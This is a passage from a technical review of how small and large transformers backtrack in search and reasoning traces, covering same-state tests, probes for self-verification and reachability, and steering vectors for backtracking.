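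Some of the ordinary model's disagreements may be harmless, because the comparison covers the whole action, including the choice of variable, and two variables can be equally good to try next. Another test therefore covers only the choice between continuing and retreating. It uses 1,314 SAT states, 113 of which contain an exposed contradiction, and counts a retreat when the probability of retreating relative to continuing exceeds 0.5.

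| Attention | Earlier steps | AUC | Contradictions missed | False retreats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | shown | 0.944 | 51% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | removed | 0.772 | 99% | 2.7% |
| SSA | shown or removed | 0.904 | 54% | 9.2% |

When the earlier steps are available, as they were in training, the ordinary model ranks the states better than the masked one and makes fewer false retreats. Path dependence hurts its performance when those steps are absent, because it then misses almost every contradiction.

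Both models miss about half of the contradictions even at their best, which is surprising because these contradictions count as visible. This may be because a step does not always show the whole contradiction. In a trace that Phua and colleagues print, the failing step contains one clause, which forces a variable to be true. The model has to look in the puzzle itself for the clause that forces the same variable to be false.

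The threshold also matters. On graph colouring, the masked model ranks the states perfectly (AUC 1.000) but misses about 97% of the contradictions at a threshold of 0.5. The Sudoku probes had the same problem late in a trace.

In a separate test on SAT puzzles with 30 variables, an exact method chose the variables and the model only decided whether to retreat. The masked model was right every time, and the ordinary one was right 68% of the time on average, with very large differences between training runs.

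### Results on whole puzzles

Phua and colleagues then let the models search in two formats. In the first, the trace grows as usual. In the second, the program discards the earlier steps and gives the model only the puzzle and the current state. They also varied the information about the state that each step includes. The table shows the percentage of 50-variable SAT puzzles the models solved.

| What each step restates | Attention | Growing trace | Rebuilt state |
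|---|---|---|---|
| Variables with their open values | SSA | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Variables with their open values | ordinary | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Remaining clauses | SSA | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Remaining clauses | ordinary | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Variable names only | SSA | 4.7 | not tested |
| Variable names only | ordinary | 18.2 | not tested |

The model works well only with both the mask and a usable description of the state, so Phua and colleagues conclude that both repairs are necessary. Without that description, the mask hides information the model needs, and without the mask, the model still depends on its history.

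The fall from 16.5% to 4.8% is not purely a measure of path dependence, because the rebuilt format, which puts a late state directly after the puzzle, was also new to the ordinary model. Unfamiliarity is probably not the whole explanation, since a model trained with half of the earlier steps randomly removed did no better, at 3.8%. But a transformer with ordinary attention reached 93.0% when Phua and colleagues trained it on 100,000 separate states, so ordinary attention can learn the rule if the training data contain no paths.

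The masked model's rise from 28.9% to 93.4% needs a different explanation, because the model cannot read the earlier steps in either format. Phua and colleagues attribute the low score to token positions beyond the range seen in training. The token limit probably also contributed, since 70.3% of the masked model's searches ran out of tokens with a growing trace, but only 6.6% did with rebuilt states.

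This difference between formats affects another of their claims. They report that the masked model's learned retreats close 90.3% of the gap between a search that retreats only when propagation exposes a contradiction, which solves 32.2%, and one with perfect knowledge of dead ends. That comparison uses the masked model's 93.4% result with rebuilt states, while the 32.2% appears to come from growing traces. With a growing trace, the masked model solved 28.9%, slightly less than the search without learned retreats.

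The mask also helps on other tasks. On graphs with 50 nodes, the masked model solved 96.2% of colouring problems and the ordinary model solved 0.2%. In Blocks World, the masked model scored 50.7% against the ordinary model's 8.7% with five blocks, and 16.1% against 5.2% with seven. In parsing, the masked model succeeded every time in both formats, while the ordinary model did much worse with rebuilt states.

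None of these tasks is hard for a conventional solver. Simple rules combined with the same outside program solved every SAT puzzle. The experiments show what small transformers learn from solver traces. Larger models, or models that do their own propagation, may learn something else.

### Foreseeing a dead end

All of these results concern retreats after propagation has exposed a contradiction. A model could also retreat earlier, from a dead end not yet visible, such as b=0 in the four-clause puzzle. The right decision still depends only on the state, but the model has to look ahead to find it.

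When Phua and colleagues gave their search an exact test for dead ends, the share of SAT puzzles it solved rose from 50.8% to 100%. They also tried to learn such a test by training two classifiers on correct labels, but neither ever triggered a retreat at the default thresholds. Other thresholds did trigger retreats, but the search then abandoned good branches and solved fewer puzzles. One likely reason for these failures is that the training traces rarely contain the states that the model reaches in its own searches.

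Wrongly rejecting a good position also does much more harm than overlooking a dead end. If a test for dead ends rejects a good position with probability α, it accepts every position on a path of M decisions to a solution with probability (1 − α)ᴹ, which is only 36% for α = 0.05 and M = 20. Overlooking a dead end only takes extra time, because the search retreats once the contradiction appears. Phua and colleagues confirmed this by adding errors to the exact test. Overlooking half of the dead ends did not lower the solve rate, but rejecting 20% of good positions lowered it to 55.9%.

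Rejecting 5% of good positions still left 96% of the puzzles solved. This is far more than the 36% given by the formula, because many SAT puzzles have more than one solution. A proper Sudoku has only one, so false retreats would probably reduce the share of puzzles solved by more there.

### An earlier test on maps and games

A same-state test can reveal problems that probes miss. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi rides. They then checked whether each model allowed the same continuations after pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination.

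| Training routes | Probe for the current intersection | Same-state score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A probe could read the current intersection from each model, but the models often treated two routes to the same intersection differently, which made them fragile. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the first model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%.

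Phua and colleagues found a similar mismatch. A linear probe could read the correct decision slightly more accurately from their ordinary model, which depended on its path, than from the masked one (92.4% versus 89.6%).

### A same-state test for any model

For the Sudoku model, suitable pairs are easy to produce. Its solver chooses at random among the available deductions, so the same wrong guess can lead to failed branches of different lengths and contents. After the pop, the search state is the same each time. The procedure has six steps:

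1. **Define the state.** For a Sudoku push, it should include the board, the rejected candidates that still apply, and the open guesses in order. The definition must be fixed before looking at any results.
2. **Build the pairs.** A program replays many traces of the same puzzle and selects moments with equal states and different histories. Error estimates should treat each puzzle, not each pair, as one independent case.
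3. **Separate length from content.** In one group of pairs, the failed branches have equal lengths but different placements. In another, the lengths differ too. If only the second group shows an effect, the model is probably responding to its position in the trace.
4. **Compare the outputs.** The researcher records how often the top choice agrees and how far the probabilities of a retreat differ. Disagreements between two correct choices belong in a separate count from those where one choice is wrong.
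5. **Compare the probe readings.** Board probes show whether the internal boards differ as well. Probes for being on the right track can be compared in the same way.
6. **Add pairs with different states.** A model that always continues would pass every same-state test.

The sixth step addresses a problem that Phua and colleagues encountered when they trained a model with an extra loss that penalised different outputs for the same state. The model's decisions hardly changed when they removed the history, but it missed every contradiction. Vafa and colleagues' model trained on random walks had the opposite weakness. It almost always distinguished different states but treated many identical ones as different.

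The results of the fourth and fifth steps are more informative together. If the boards match but the outputs differ, the path influences the decision through something other than the board. If the boards differ but the outputs match, what remains of the failed branch may not be affecting the decision. If both differ, restating the board in the trace can help find the cause. If the difference then disappears, scattered retrieval was probably responsible.

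Free text has no push and pop tokens, so the researcher must first reconstruct the states. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents written reasoning as a tree of states that each step can create, verify, prune or revisit. Two states may look equal but differ in a detail that matters to the solution, so a difference in output is weaker evidence that the path affects the decision than it would be in Sudoku.

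### Path effects in larger models

Larger language models also show path effects, though no published test matches states as exactly as the SAT pairs do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers. At each turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running sum. The researchers inserted wrong sums into the history and measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model updated the previous sum correctly. They always measured at the same turn, so the length of the history could not explain the differences in accuracy.

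Models that answered directly made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, even at more than 200 billion parameters, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue the pattern in their context, or that it may have helped that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context.

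Failed branches also affect mathematical reasoning. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took reasoning traces that had ended in a wrong answer and cut them off after a failed branch. The model then continued from the text with the branch kept, removed, or replaced by a short summary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each case.

| Model | Branch edited | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
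|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a failed branch also deletes the record that it failed, so the first two columns of results compare different search states. The summary keeps that record, so comparing "kept" with "summarised" is closer to a same-state test. The two differ by 1.4 to 12.9 points. This may overstate the usual effect, because Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had gone wrong, which probably contain more misleading branches than most.

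Restating the state does not always protect a large model from its history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the models write down a counter and read it back at every step, yet inserted blocks of text still disturb the counter much more than they disturb the other work in each step. Phua and colleagues suggest clearing the context and rebuilding the state before each decision, but they did not test this on language models. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes such a system, in which a separately trained model produces the next state from the current state and the latest action.

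Clearing the context can also discard useful information from earlier attempts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) studies when attempts that build on past failures can do better than independent ones. A failed attempt may reveal more than that one value is wrong, such as which earlier assumption caused the failure. If the definition of the state omits this information, a model's sensible use of it will count as path dependence in a same-state test.

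## Finding what judges an attempt as failed

Comparing two paths to the same position can show that a failed branch still influences a model's decision, but not which parts of the model make the decision. To find those parts, a researcher needs many positions where the model has just judged an attempt, and a clear record of each judgement. Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target, provides both, because a model that tries a complete expression ends with a single number and can immediately write whether it is the target.

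A model could also judge an attempt before finishing it, by working out whether the remaining numbers can still make the target. Recognising a dead end this way takes much more work than rejecting a finished attempt, because the model has to look ahead through the calculations that are still possible. To reject a finished attempt, it only has to compare two numbers that both appear in its context. Researchers have located parts of the mechanism for this comparison, but the evidence about dead ends is much weaker.

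### A verdict after every attempt

Lee, Sun and colleagues studied the comparison in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 36 layers and 576 attention heads, on puzzles with three or four numbers. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Neither reward depended directly on the model's verdicts on its attempts.

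Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied, and the trained model here always writes its attempts in the same format. For example, given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it tries four wrong expressions and marks each "(not 28)". It then tries 40 × 14 / 20 and marks it "(this works)". A program can therefore find every verdict in a trace.

The model judges an attempt by the number it has written, which may not be the true value of the expression. In one trace, the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. Its first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, is correct, but it miscalculates 87 − 38 as 116 and arrives at 113, which it correctly marks "(not 46)".

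Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on 327,680 positions to predict whether an attempt had reached the target. They read the residual stream at the end of the result, where the next token is an opening bracket whether or not the attempt succeeded, so the probe could not rely on the model's prediction of the next token. Accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. They do not report how many attempts succeeded, which matters because a probe that always predicted failure would be right four times out of five in the 28 example. Successful attempts also come last in a trace, so position could help the probe a little.

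Steering provides some evidence that the probe's direction affects the verdict. When Lee and colleagues added the success direction in layers 24 to 36, the model accepted 52 in a puzzle whose target was 46, and 66 in one whose target was 68. In a third puzzle, it wrote an exclamation mark after a wrong result but then kept searching. They present these cases only as examples and did not measure how often steering works.

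### Vectors that promote words of success or failure

Lee and colleagues next used the probes to find relevant MLP neurons. In this model, a neuron computes two numbers from the stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results to get its activation. In each layer, the researchers compared the probe's directions with the vectors that the neurons add to the stream. They selected the 50 vectors most similar to the success direction and the 50 most similar to the failure direction, 0.9% of the total.

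They applied the unembedding to these vectors to see which tokens each one promotes. Some vectors from the later layers promote words such as "yes", "exactly" and "correctly", and others promote words for "failed", "not enough" and "can't reach". The success words are often English, and the failure words are often Chinese. Negating a vector often reverses its meaning. For example, the negative of a vector for "correctly" promotes "wrong" and "incorrect".

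Switching off the success vectors weakened the verdict but did not usually reverse it. In the text, Lee and colleagues report that the probability of "this", the first word of "this works", fell from 0.98 to 0.70, but a figure caption gives 0.54. Both numbers come from the same intervention. A fuller version of the figure in the appendix shows that 0.54 is the logit-lens reading one layer before the last, where the intact model gives 0.86, and that 0.70 is the reading after the last layer. (The appendix caption gives a third value, 0.51, which does not match either version of the figure.)

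| Attempt and intervention | Top token after layer 35 | Top token after layer 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, model intact | "this", 0.86 | "this", 0.98 |
| Correct, success vectors off | "this", 0.54 | "this", 0.70 |
| Correct, heads that attend to the target off | "not", 0.21 | "not", 0.25 |
| Wrong, model intact | "not", 0.22 | "not", 0.25 |

It is unclear why "not" has a probability of only 0.25 after a wrong attempt in the intact model. But the last two rows are nearly identical, so without certain attention heads the model treats a correct attempt much like a wrong one.

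### Tracing the verdict back to three heads

Those heads connect the result to the target. Lee and colleagues found 33 heads that give at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model has just written a correct result. All but one are in the first 22 layers, mostly before the success vectors. Lee and colleagues call them previous-token heads because they attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, though the name more often refers to heads that attend to the token immediately before. Such a head can compare the two numbers by attending to an earlier copy of the number just written. If that copy is the target, the head can pass on a signal that the numbers match.

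To narrow the 33 heads down, the researchers calculated from the weights how strongly each one could activate the success neurons. If H is the matrix that turns what a head reads into what it writes, and gᵢ and uᵢ are the two input directions of success neuron i, the head's score is

(1/N) Σᵢ s(gᵢH) · (uᵢH),

where s is the neuron's nonlinear function and N is the number of neurons included. The score ignores interactions between heads and everything that happens between the head and the neuron. They then switched off heads one at a time, adding to those already off, until the model failed to validate any of its correct solutions. With N = 200, this took only three heads, all of them in layer 17.

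The main test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and validated. The researchers switched off the chosen heads only when a verdict was due. Switching off either all 33 heads or just the three made the model reject its correct solutions almost every time. It typically wrote something such as "62 (not 62" and kept searching. In some cases, which Lee and colleagues count as partial successes, it rejected a correct attempt but still gave it as the answer. They also switched off random sets of three and 33 heads as baselines.

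Removing the three heads also lowered the activations of most of the leading success neurons to around zero or below, which supports the proposed path from the heads to the neurons. The path does not depend on these neurons alone, since the model still tended to output "this" when they were switched off. Surprisingly, also switching off the failure neurons made the model miss its correct solutions more often. Lee and colleagues explain that the nonlinear function gives inactive neurons small negative activations instead of zero, so an inactive failure neuron adds a little of its vector in reverse, pushing the residual stream towards success.

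All 300 test cases were correct attempts, so the experiment shows that the model needs these heads to label a correct attempt as correct, but not that the heads detect failure. The model may write "not" by default unless the heads signal a match, which would explain why removing them makes it label correct attempts as wrong. A simple test would be to remove the heads after wrong attempts. If "not" is the default, the model should still write it.

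### Why three heads are not the whole mechanism

Lee and colleagues describe the three heads as a necessary component of a possibly larger circuit. To describe the full circuit, researchers would also need to explain how the model recognises the two numbers as equal and what happens between layer 17 and the final verdict. They would then have to show that the identified parts are enough to produce correct verdicts, because removing heads tests only whether the model needs them.

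The choice of heads also depends on the ranking. With six other rankings, between six and 17 heads had to be removed to disable the check completely, rather than three. (One entry in the results gives the number as 100 but lists only six heads.) All six lists include head 14 of layer 17 and at least one of the other two heads in the original set, 10 and 11. If the lists are in order of removal, three of them end with the head that completes the original set. These three heads therefore seem especially important, although one list leaves out head 10 and another leaves out head 11, so removing other heads can have the same effect.

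The base model, before reinforcement learning, can solve the same puzzles in the same format when its prompt includes five worked examples. Removing the heads that attend to the target almost always disrupted its verdicts too, counting partial successes. Removing only the three heads had a smaller effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism already existed in the base model and that reinforcement learning concentrated it in fewer heads.

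However, reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a check more accurate. Yu et al. (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained tiny transformers on tasks that included Sudoku. Reinforcement learning made them reflect more often, but it did not reliably reduce their verification errors.

The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, are much less specific. Lee and colleagues adapted the Countdown model's probe to it by learning a linear map between the two models' token embeddings, and found similar success and failure vectors. But they had to lower the attention threshold to 5%, which selected 552 of the model's 1,920 heads. Turning off 351 of these, or 18% of all heads, disrupted nearly all the verdicts. Most disruptions were only partial, because the model marked the correct result as wrong, then wrote "Wait" and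 corrected itself. If the heads were again off only when a verdict was due, the model could have repeated the comparison with all of them working.

Lee and colleagues distinguish checks that compare against something in the context from checks that rely on general knowledge. They studied only the first kind, and the check may work differently when the target is not in the prompt. Sudoku is also a favourable case because a repeated digit is visible in the context, so their method could help explain how the Sudoku model recognises a contradiction. A researcher would look for neurons that raise the logit of the pop token, then for earlier heads that activate them.

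### Recognising a dead end before the numbers run out

In Countdown, even a legal first move can put the target out of reach. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the example of making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. The solution is (97 − 40) / (14 − 11), so the player has to plan two subtractions whose results divide to give 19.

Models that do not look ahead may not detect that they cannot reach the goal until the numbers run out. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) checks whether the two sides of each equation in models' Countdown solutions are equal, and interprets the pattern of false equations as a sign of this late detection. A comparison like the one Lee and colleagues studied would be enough to detect the failure at that point.

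Foresight is easy to confuse with closeness to the target. The small puzzle in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, in which 2, 3 and 5 must all go into making 10, shows why. The search tries three first moves:

| First move | Numbers left | Distance from 10 to the nearest number | Distance from 10 to the sum | Can they make 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 3, 10 | 0 | 3 | no |
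| 2 × 3 = 6 | 5, 6 | 4 | 1 | no |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | yes |

Ranking the three positions by their nearest number puts them in exactly the wrong order, since the one that already contains a 10 is a dead end. The sum ranks them correctly, so a probe that detected only the sum would appear to recognise dead ends here but would fail on other puzzles. With a target of 20, for example, the sum ranks 8 and 13, which cannot make 20, above 4 and 5, which can. This confusion is a risk because some of the solvers that Gandhi and colleagues used to generate their training traces chose moves by the distance between the sum and the target. Representing that distance would help a model predict such traces, whether or not the model can look ahead.

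### ChainSearch

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for this kind of foresight. Its task, ChainSearch, uses six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. The player does not have to use every number, and every result must be a positive integer. Each step of a trace gives the current numbers, a calculation and the numbers left afterwards. A BACK token abandons a branch, and the trace then writes out the restored numbers. The model therefore only has to judge the current state and never has to reconstruct an earlier one.

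The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch. It first learned the format from about 6.9 million random searches, because models trained only on solver traces made arithmetic mistakes and repeated themselves. It then learned from about 808,000 traces that reached the target. The researchers kept all puzzles with the same target in the same part of the data, since two puzzles that differ in one unused number can have almost identical solutions.

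The finished model gave a correct final expression for 71.1% of test puzzles. Its calculations were legal 96.4% of the time, and 95.2% of the states it wrote down followed correctly from the calculation. If the errors were independent, about 29% of traces with seven state changes would contain at least one wrong state. Some of these errors would be harmless because they occur in abandoned branches, but others could make the final answer wrong even if the model had searched well.

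Nwadike and colleagues collected 115,367 traces from the model and trained probes at every attention head, in the residual stream, on the MLP outputs and on the final vector. They gave each position two labels:

- **Reachability:** whether the numbers now left can still make the target.
- **Final-answer correctness:** whether the whole trace ends in a correct expression.

The reachability and final-answer correctness labels can disagree in both successful and failed searches. In a successful search, a position in a dead-end branch still counts as correct under final-answer correctness because the trace later reaches the target. In a failed search, every position counts as incorrect, including the start, where the puzzle still had a solution. Only reachability describes the position itself, while final-answer correctness is closer to a forecast of success, like the confidence signals that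 researchers have found in general reasoning models.

### What the probes found

On 16,114 test traces, the probes for final-answer correctness did better than chance early in the trace. Their AUC dipped slightly at first, then rose steadily to about 0.94 at the end. The curve was almost the same when the researchers excluded traces with more than eight retreats, so unusually long searches are not the main cause of the rise.

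The high value at the end is weak evidence of foresight, because by then the current state may contain the target, and the model may have written its SUCCESS token and much of its answer. A probe could get close to 0.94 by detecting a match of the kind that Lee and colleagues studied. The earlier positions are more informative, but a probe could also predict well there from features that make the puzzle easy, or from signs that the model has already made a mistake.

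Nwadike and colleagues state that reachability is also linearly decodable, but they give no AUC or accuracy for it. They computed a direction for each of the two labels as the difference between average vectors. At attention heads, the two labels' directions had cosine similarities of around 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees. If the model had a single internal signal for being on the right track, the similarities would have been much closer to 1.

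There is also a problem with their main example of a dead end. A player has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and begins with 6 × 75 = 450. Nwadike and colleagues say that the numbers left, 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, cannot reach 425 without backtracking. They can:

450 − 50 / (3 − 10 / 10) = 450 − 25 = 425.

Every intermediate result is a positive integer, so the solution is legal. The mistake may affect only the example. But if the labels came from a program that missed this solution, other good positions in the data could also be labeled "unreachable". Checking a sample of labels with an independent exact solver would show whether the mistake extends to the data.

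### The training solver also retreats from good positions

Even with perfect labels, this model may have had little need to learn to recognise dead ends. Its solver uses a modified A*, a search method that always continues from the position with the lowest estimated total cost. The estimate adds the number of calculations so far to a score based on human players' strategies, such as getting close to the target early and adjusting later. The solver writes BACK when it moves to a more promising position elsewhere, whether or not the current one is a dead end.

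In one training trace, the target is 202 and the solver begins with 8 × 25 = 200. A 2 is still available, so the solver is one addition away from the answer, but it backtracks. It tries 6 × 25 and 6 × 50, then returns to 8 × 25, adds the 2 and finishes. A model that imitates this trace learns to abandon a position from which it could have solved the puzzle immediately.

ChainSearch therefore differs from the Sudoku traces, whose solver backtracks only at contradictions. To predict the next BACK, a ChainSearch model needs to estimate the solver's rating of how promising a position is. Reachability may correlate with that rating, so a probe could detect reachability to some extent even if the model never computes it.

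### Steering towards a correct answer

Nwadike and colleagues next tested whether the directions could improve the model's search. They compared three kinds: the probe weights, the difference between the average vectors of correct and incorrect cases, and a vector that they optimised directly to make correct final answers more probable. For each puzzle, they generated one trace with steering and one without. They counted how often steering made a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, and how often the next state gained or lost reachability.

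None of the directions helped consistently. The table gives some of the final-answer results from steering attention heads, each measured on 256 puzzles. The first two rows are among the best.

| Direction | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Without steering, about 74 of the 256 answers would be wrong at the model's usual accuracy, so even the best settings corrected only a few. Choosing the heads with the clearest separation between correct and incorrect cases worked no better than choosing heads at random. Reversing the direction did not reliably reverse the effect, and steering at many positions mostly did harm. The interventions changed the length of the traces and the number of retreats, but in no consistent pattern.

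Nwadike and colleagues conclude that a linearly decodable signal need not provide a useful direction for steering. The results support this, but do not show that the model does not use reachability, because steering could fail even if the model had a direction that represented whether the target was still within reach. Adding that direction at a dead end would not create a solution, and might only make the model stay there longer. Adding it at a good position would not specify which calculation to do next.

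In their steering examples, Lee and colleagues measured the judgement more directly, by testing whether the model would accept a wrong result. The equivalent in ChainSearch is the choice between BACK and continuing. A researcher could patch the reachability direction just after the model has written a state, then measure how the logit of BACK changes relative to that of the token that continues the search. If the model uses the direction to decide when to backtrack, making a good position look like a dead end should raise the relative logit of BACK, and the reverse patch should lower it.

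### Separating foresight from shortcuts

Before running such a test, the researcher has to check that the probe detects reachability and not a simpler property that correlates with it. The simplest such property is depth. Every ChainSearch puzzle can be solved, so a solution is always reachable from the six original numbers. Each calculation leaves one fewer number, and a wrong calculation can only remove possibilities, so dead ends become more common further into a branch. A probe could therefore score well by detecting only how many numbers are left. The same problem affects BACK tokens, since many retreats in the sample traces return to the original numbers. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why their reachability directions change so little between the BACK token and the restored state.

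The count and size of a state's numbers are also clues, since several small numbers offer more ways to adjust a result than a few large ones. Closeness to the target is another clue, as in the puzzle with 2, 3 and 5. A ChainSearch player may leave numbers unused, so any state that contains the target is reachable by definition, and a match detector would classify these states correctly without looking ahead.

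One way to control for most of these shortcuts is to keep the numbers the same and change the target. If a player must use both numbers, 3 and 10 can make 7, 13 and 30, so the state is good for a target of 13 and a dead end for a target of 12. The depth and remaining numbers are the same in both cases. Closeness to the target also helps little if the two targets are close together. Such targets can still differ greatly in difficulty. From 1, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 100, the solutions that Nwadike and colleagues list take one calculation for 101 and five for 103.

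With many such pairs, a researcher can balance the data so that neither the numbers nor the target alone predicts the label. A probe trained on only the numbers, only the target, or only the distances between the numbers and the target should then perform at chance. States that already contain the target belong in a separate group.

The results should also be broken down by how much foresight they require. With two numbers left, the model needs to consider only a few results, so it could score well by slightly extending its comparison with the target. With six numbers, Nwadike and colleagues count nearly 31 million ways to arrange a complete calculation, before removing duplicates and illegal ones. A four-layer model cannot check them all in one pass, so success with many numbers left would have to come from learned regularities.

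The training traces should also make the distinction useful for the model to learn. An exact solver could generate searches that retreat as soon as the target is out of reach, and never before. Predicting BACK would then require recognising dead ends. If a model retreated correctly but we failed to find reachability in it, that failure would be much more informative than it is for ChainSearch.

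## Backtracking in the written reasoning of general language models

Task-specific models mark backtracking explicitly. The Sudoku model writes a pop token, and the Countdown model of Lee and colleagues writes "not" after each failed attempt. General reasoning models, which answer questions of all kinds, first write out their reasoning in ordinary prose. A sentence that begins with "Wait" may withdraw a step, repeat a check or change nothing. No token indicates which earlier statements still hold, and most questions have no exact solver that could replay the trace.

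Researchers who study these models therefore tend to look for what makes a model backtrack, rather than study the board. Three groups have found directions in the residual stream that change how often a model backtracks. Their results depend on how they identify backtracking.

### Labelling retreats in prose

The easiest way to detect backtracking is to search for keywords. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of words in a trace that are "wait" or "hmm". *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used 13 words and phrases, including "actually" and "let me recheck", and counted a whole run as backtracking if it contained any of them. Any such list will sometimes be wrong, because "actually" can appear in a sentence that doesn't retract anything, and a model can abandon an approach without using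 any of the listed words.

The alternative is to have another language model judge each sentence. Ward and colleagues compared the two methods on answers to 300 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The keyword "wait" flagged 65% of the sentences GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and GPT-4o agreed with 63% of the sentences the keyword flagged. When the researchers read the flagged sentences, they judged about 83% to be backtracking. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from GPT-4o, which sometimes labelled backtracking as "uncertainty estimation". The researchers read only flagged sentences, so their check does not measure how much backtracking the keyword missed.

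Retreats are also rare, at fewer than 2% of sentences, so even small error rates matter. If 2% of sentences were retreats and a judge found them all but also flagged 1% of the other sentences, about a third of its flags would be wrong.

Steering makes keywords even less reliable. At the highest strength in the comparison, GPT-4o classified only 48% of the flagged sentences as retreats. If steering quadrupled the number of flagged sentences while this share fell from 63% to 48%, the number of retreats GPT-4o identified would only about triple.

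Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, look for answer proposals, which are easier to define. An answer proposal is a sentence in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They prompt a judge model to list every answer in the trace, use a program to tag the sentences that contain those answers, and then prompt the judge again to select the proposals. For mathematics questions, 91% of the selected sentences were real proposals, and the selection included 79% of all proposals. For multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87% and 91%. They tuned the prompts on the same 60 hand-labelled traces that produced these figures, all from one model, so accuracy elsewhere is probably somewhat lower.

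*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) uses the same model to write the traces and to label them, with its reasoning mode switched off for the labelling. The model marks each line as continuing, stalling, backtracking or finishing, and scores how clearly the line is a backtrack. The researchers can use the score to vary the threshold for counting a line as a backtrack, but a model that labels its own work may overlook the same errors it missed when writing the trace.

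Backtracking rates from different studies are hard to compare. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang and colleagues found a backtracking phrase in 35% of Qwen3-8B's runs on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used a fairly low threshold and found a backtrack in at least 93% of the same model's AIME traces. The two studies label backtracking differently, and their traces also differ in length. Only 58% of the runs in *The Value Axis* reached 2,000 tokens, while the median trace in *The Shape of Overthinking* has more than 7,000 words.

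### Building a steering vector

Once the positions have labels, researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference of means. Let P be a set of positions linked to the behaviour, Q a comparison set, and h(p) the residual stream at position p in a chosen layer. The vector is

v = (1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} h(p) − (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} h(q).

To steer the model, the researcher adds αv̂ to h during generation, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. Q can contain either only the positions without the behaviour or all positions. If a fraction f of all positions show the behaviour, using all positions for Q multiplies v by 1 − f but doesn't change its direction.

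The vector v includes every average difference between P and Q. For example, if retreats tend to come late in a trace, v will partly encode how late a step comes. A steering result therefore needs several baselines.

| Other explanation for the effect | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Any disturbance makes the model write "Wait" | random noise, or amplifying the existing stream |
| Any direction related to reasoning would work | vectors from other kinds of sentence, such as deductions or restatements of the problem |
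| The vector only raises the logit of "Wait" | its projection onto the unembedding vectors of such words |
| The vector encodes position in the trace | a vector from sets with matched positions |
| Steering produces the word without a retreat | human labels for a sample of steered text |

Ward and colleagues found that their vector had a much larger effect than noise, amplification, the overall mean, or vectors for deduction and problem set-up. But noise alone noticeably increased the use of "Wait", apparently without making the text incoherent. An increase in retreats is therefore weaker evidence for a direction than a decrease. The most convincing directions increase retreats when added and decrease them when subtracted.

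### A direction the base model already has

Ward and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. They computed vectors from tokens at various distances before each point where the model backtracked. The most effective vectors came from layer 10 of 32 and from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. Vectors from the backtracking itself were less effective. The model's tendency to backtrack may therefore begin to build while it is still writing the preceding sentence.

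The researchers then ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces and computed a vector from its residual stream. The two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is not very surprising because the reasoning model started from the base model's weights and both read the same text. The steering results are more informative. The base model's vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector induced it in the base model.

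Ward and colleagues conclude that this representation already existed before fine-tuning, which connected it to a new behaviour. It is unclear what it represents. The base model's layer-10 vector does not raise the logits of "wait" or "but", so it does more than insert these words. Vectors from later layers do raise these logits, but they steer less effectively.

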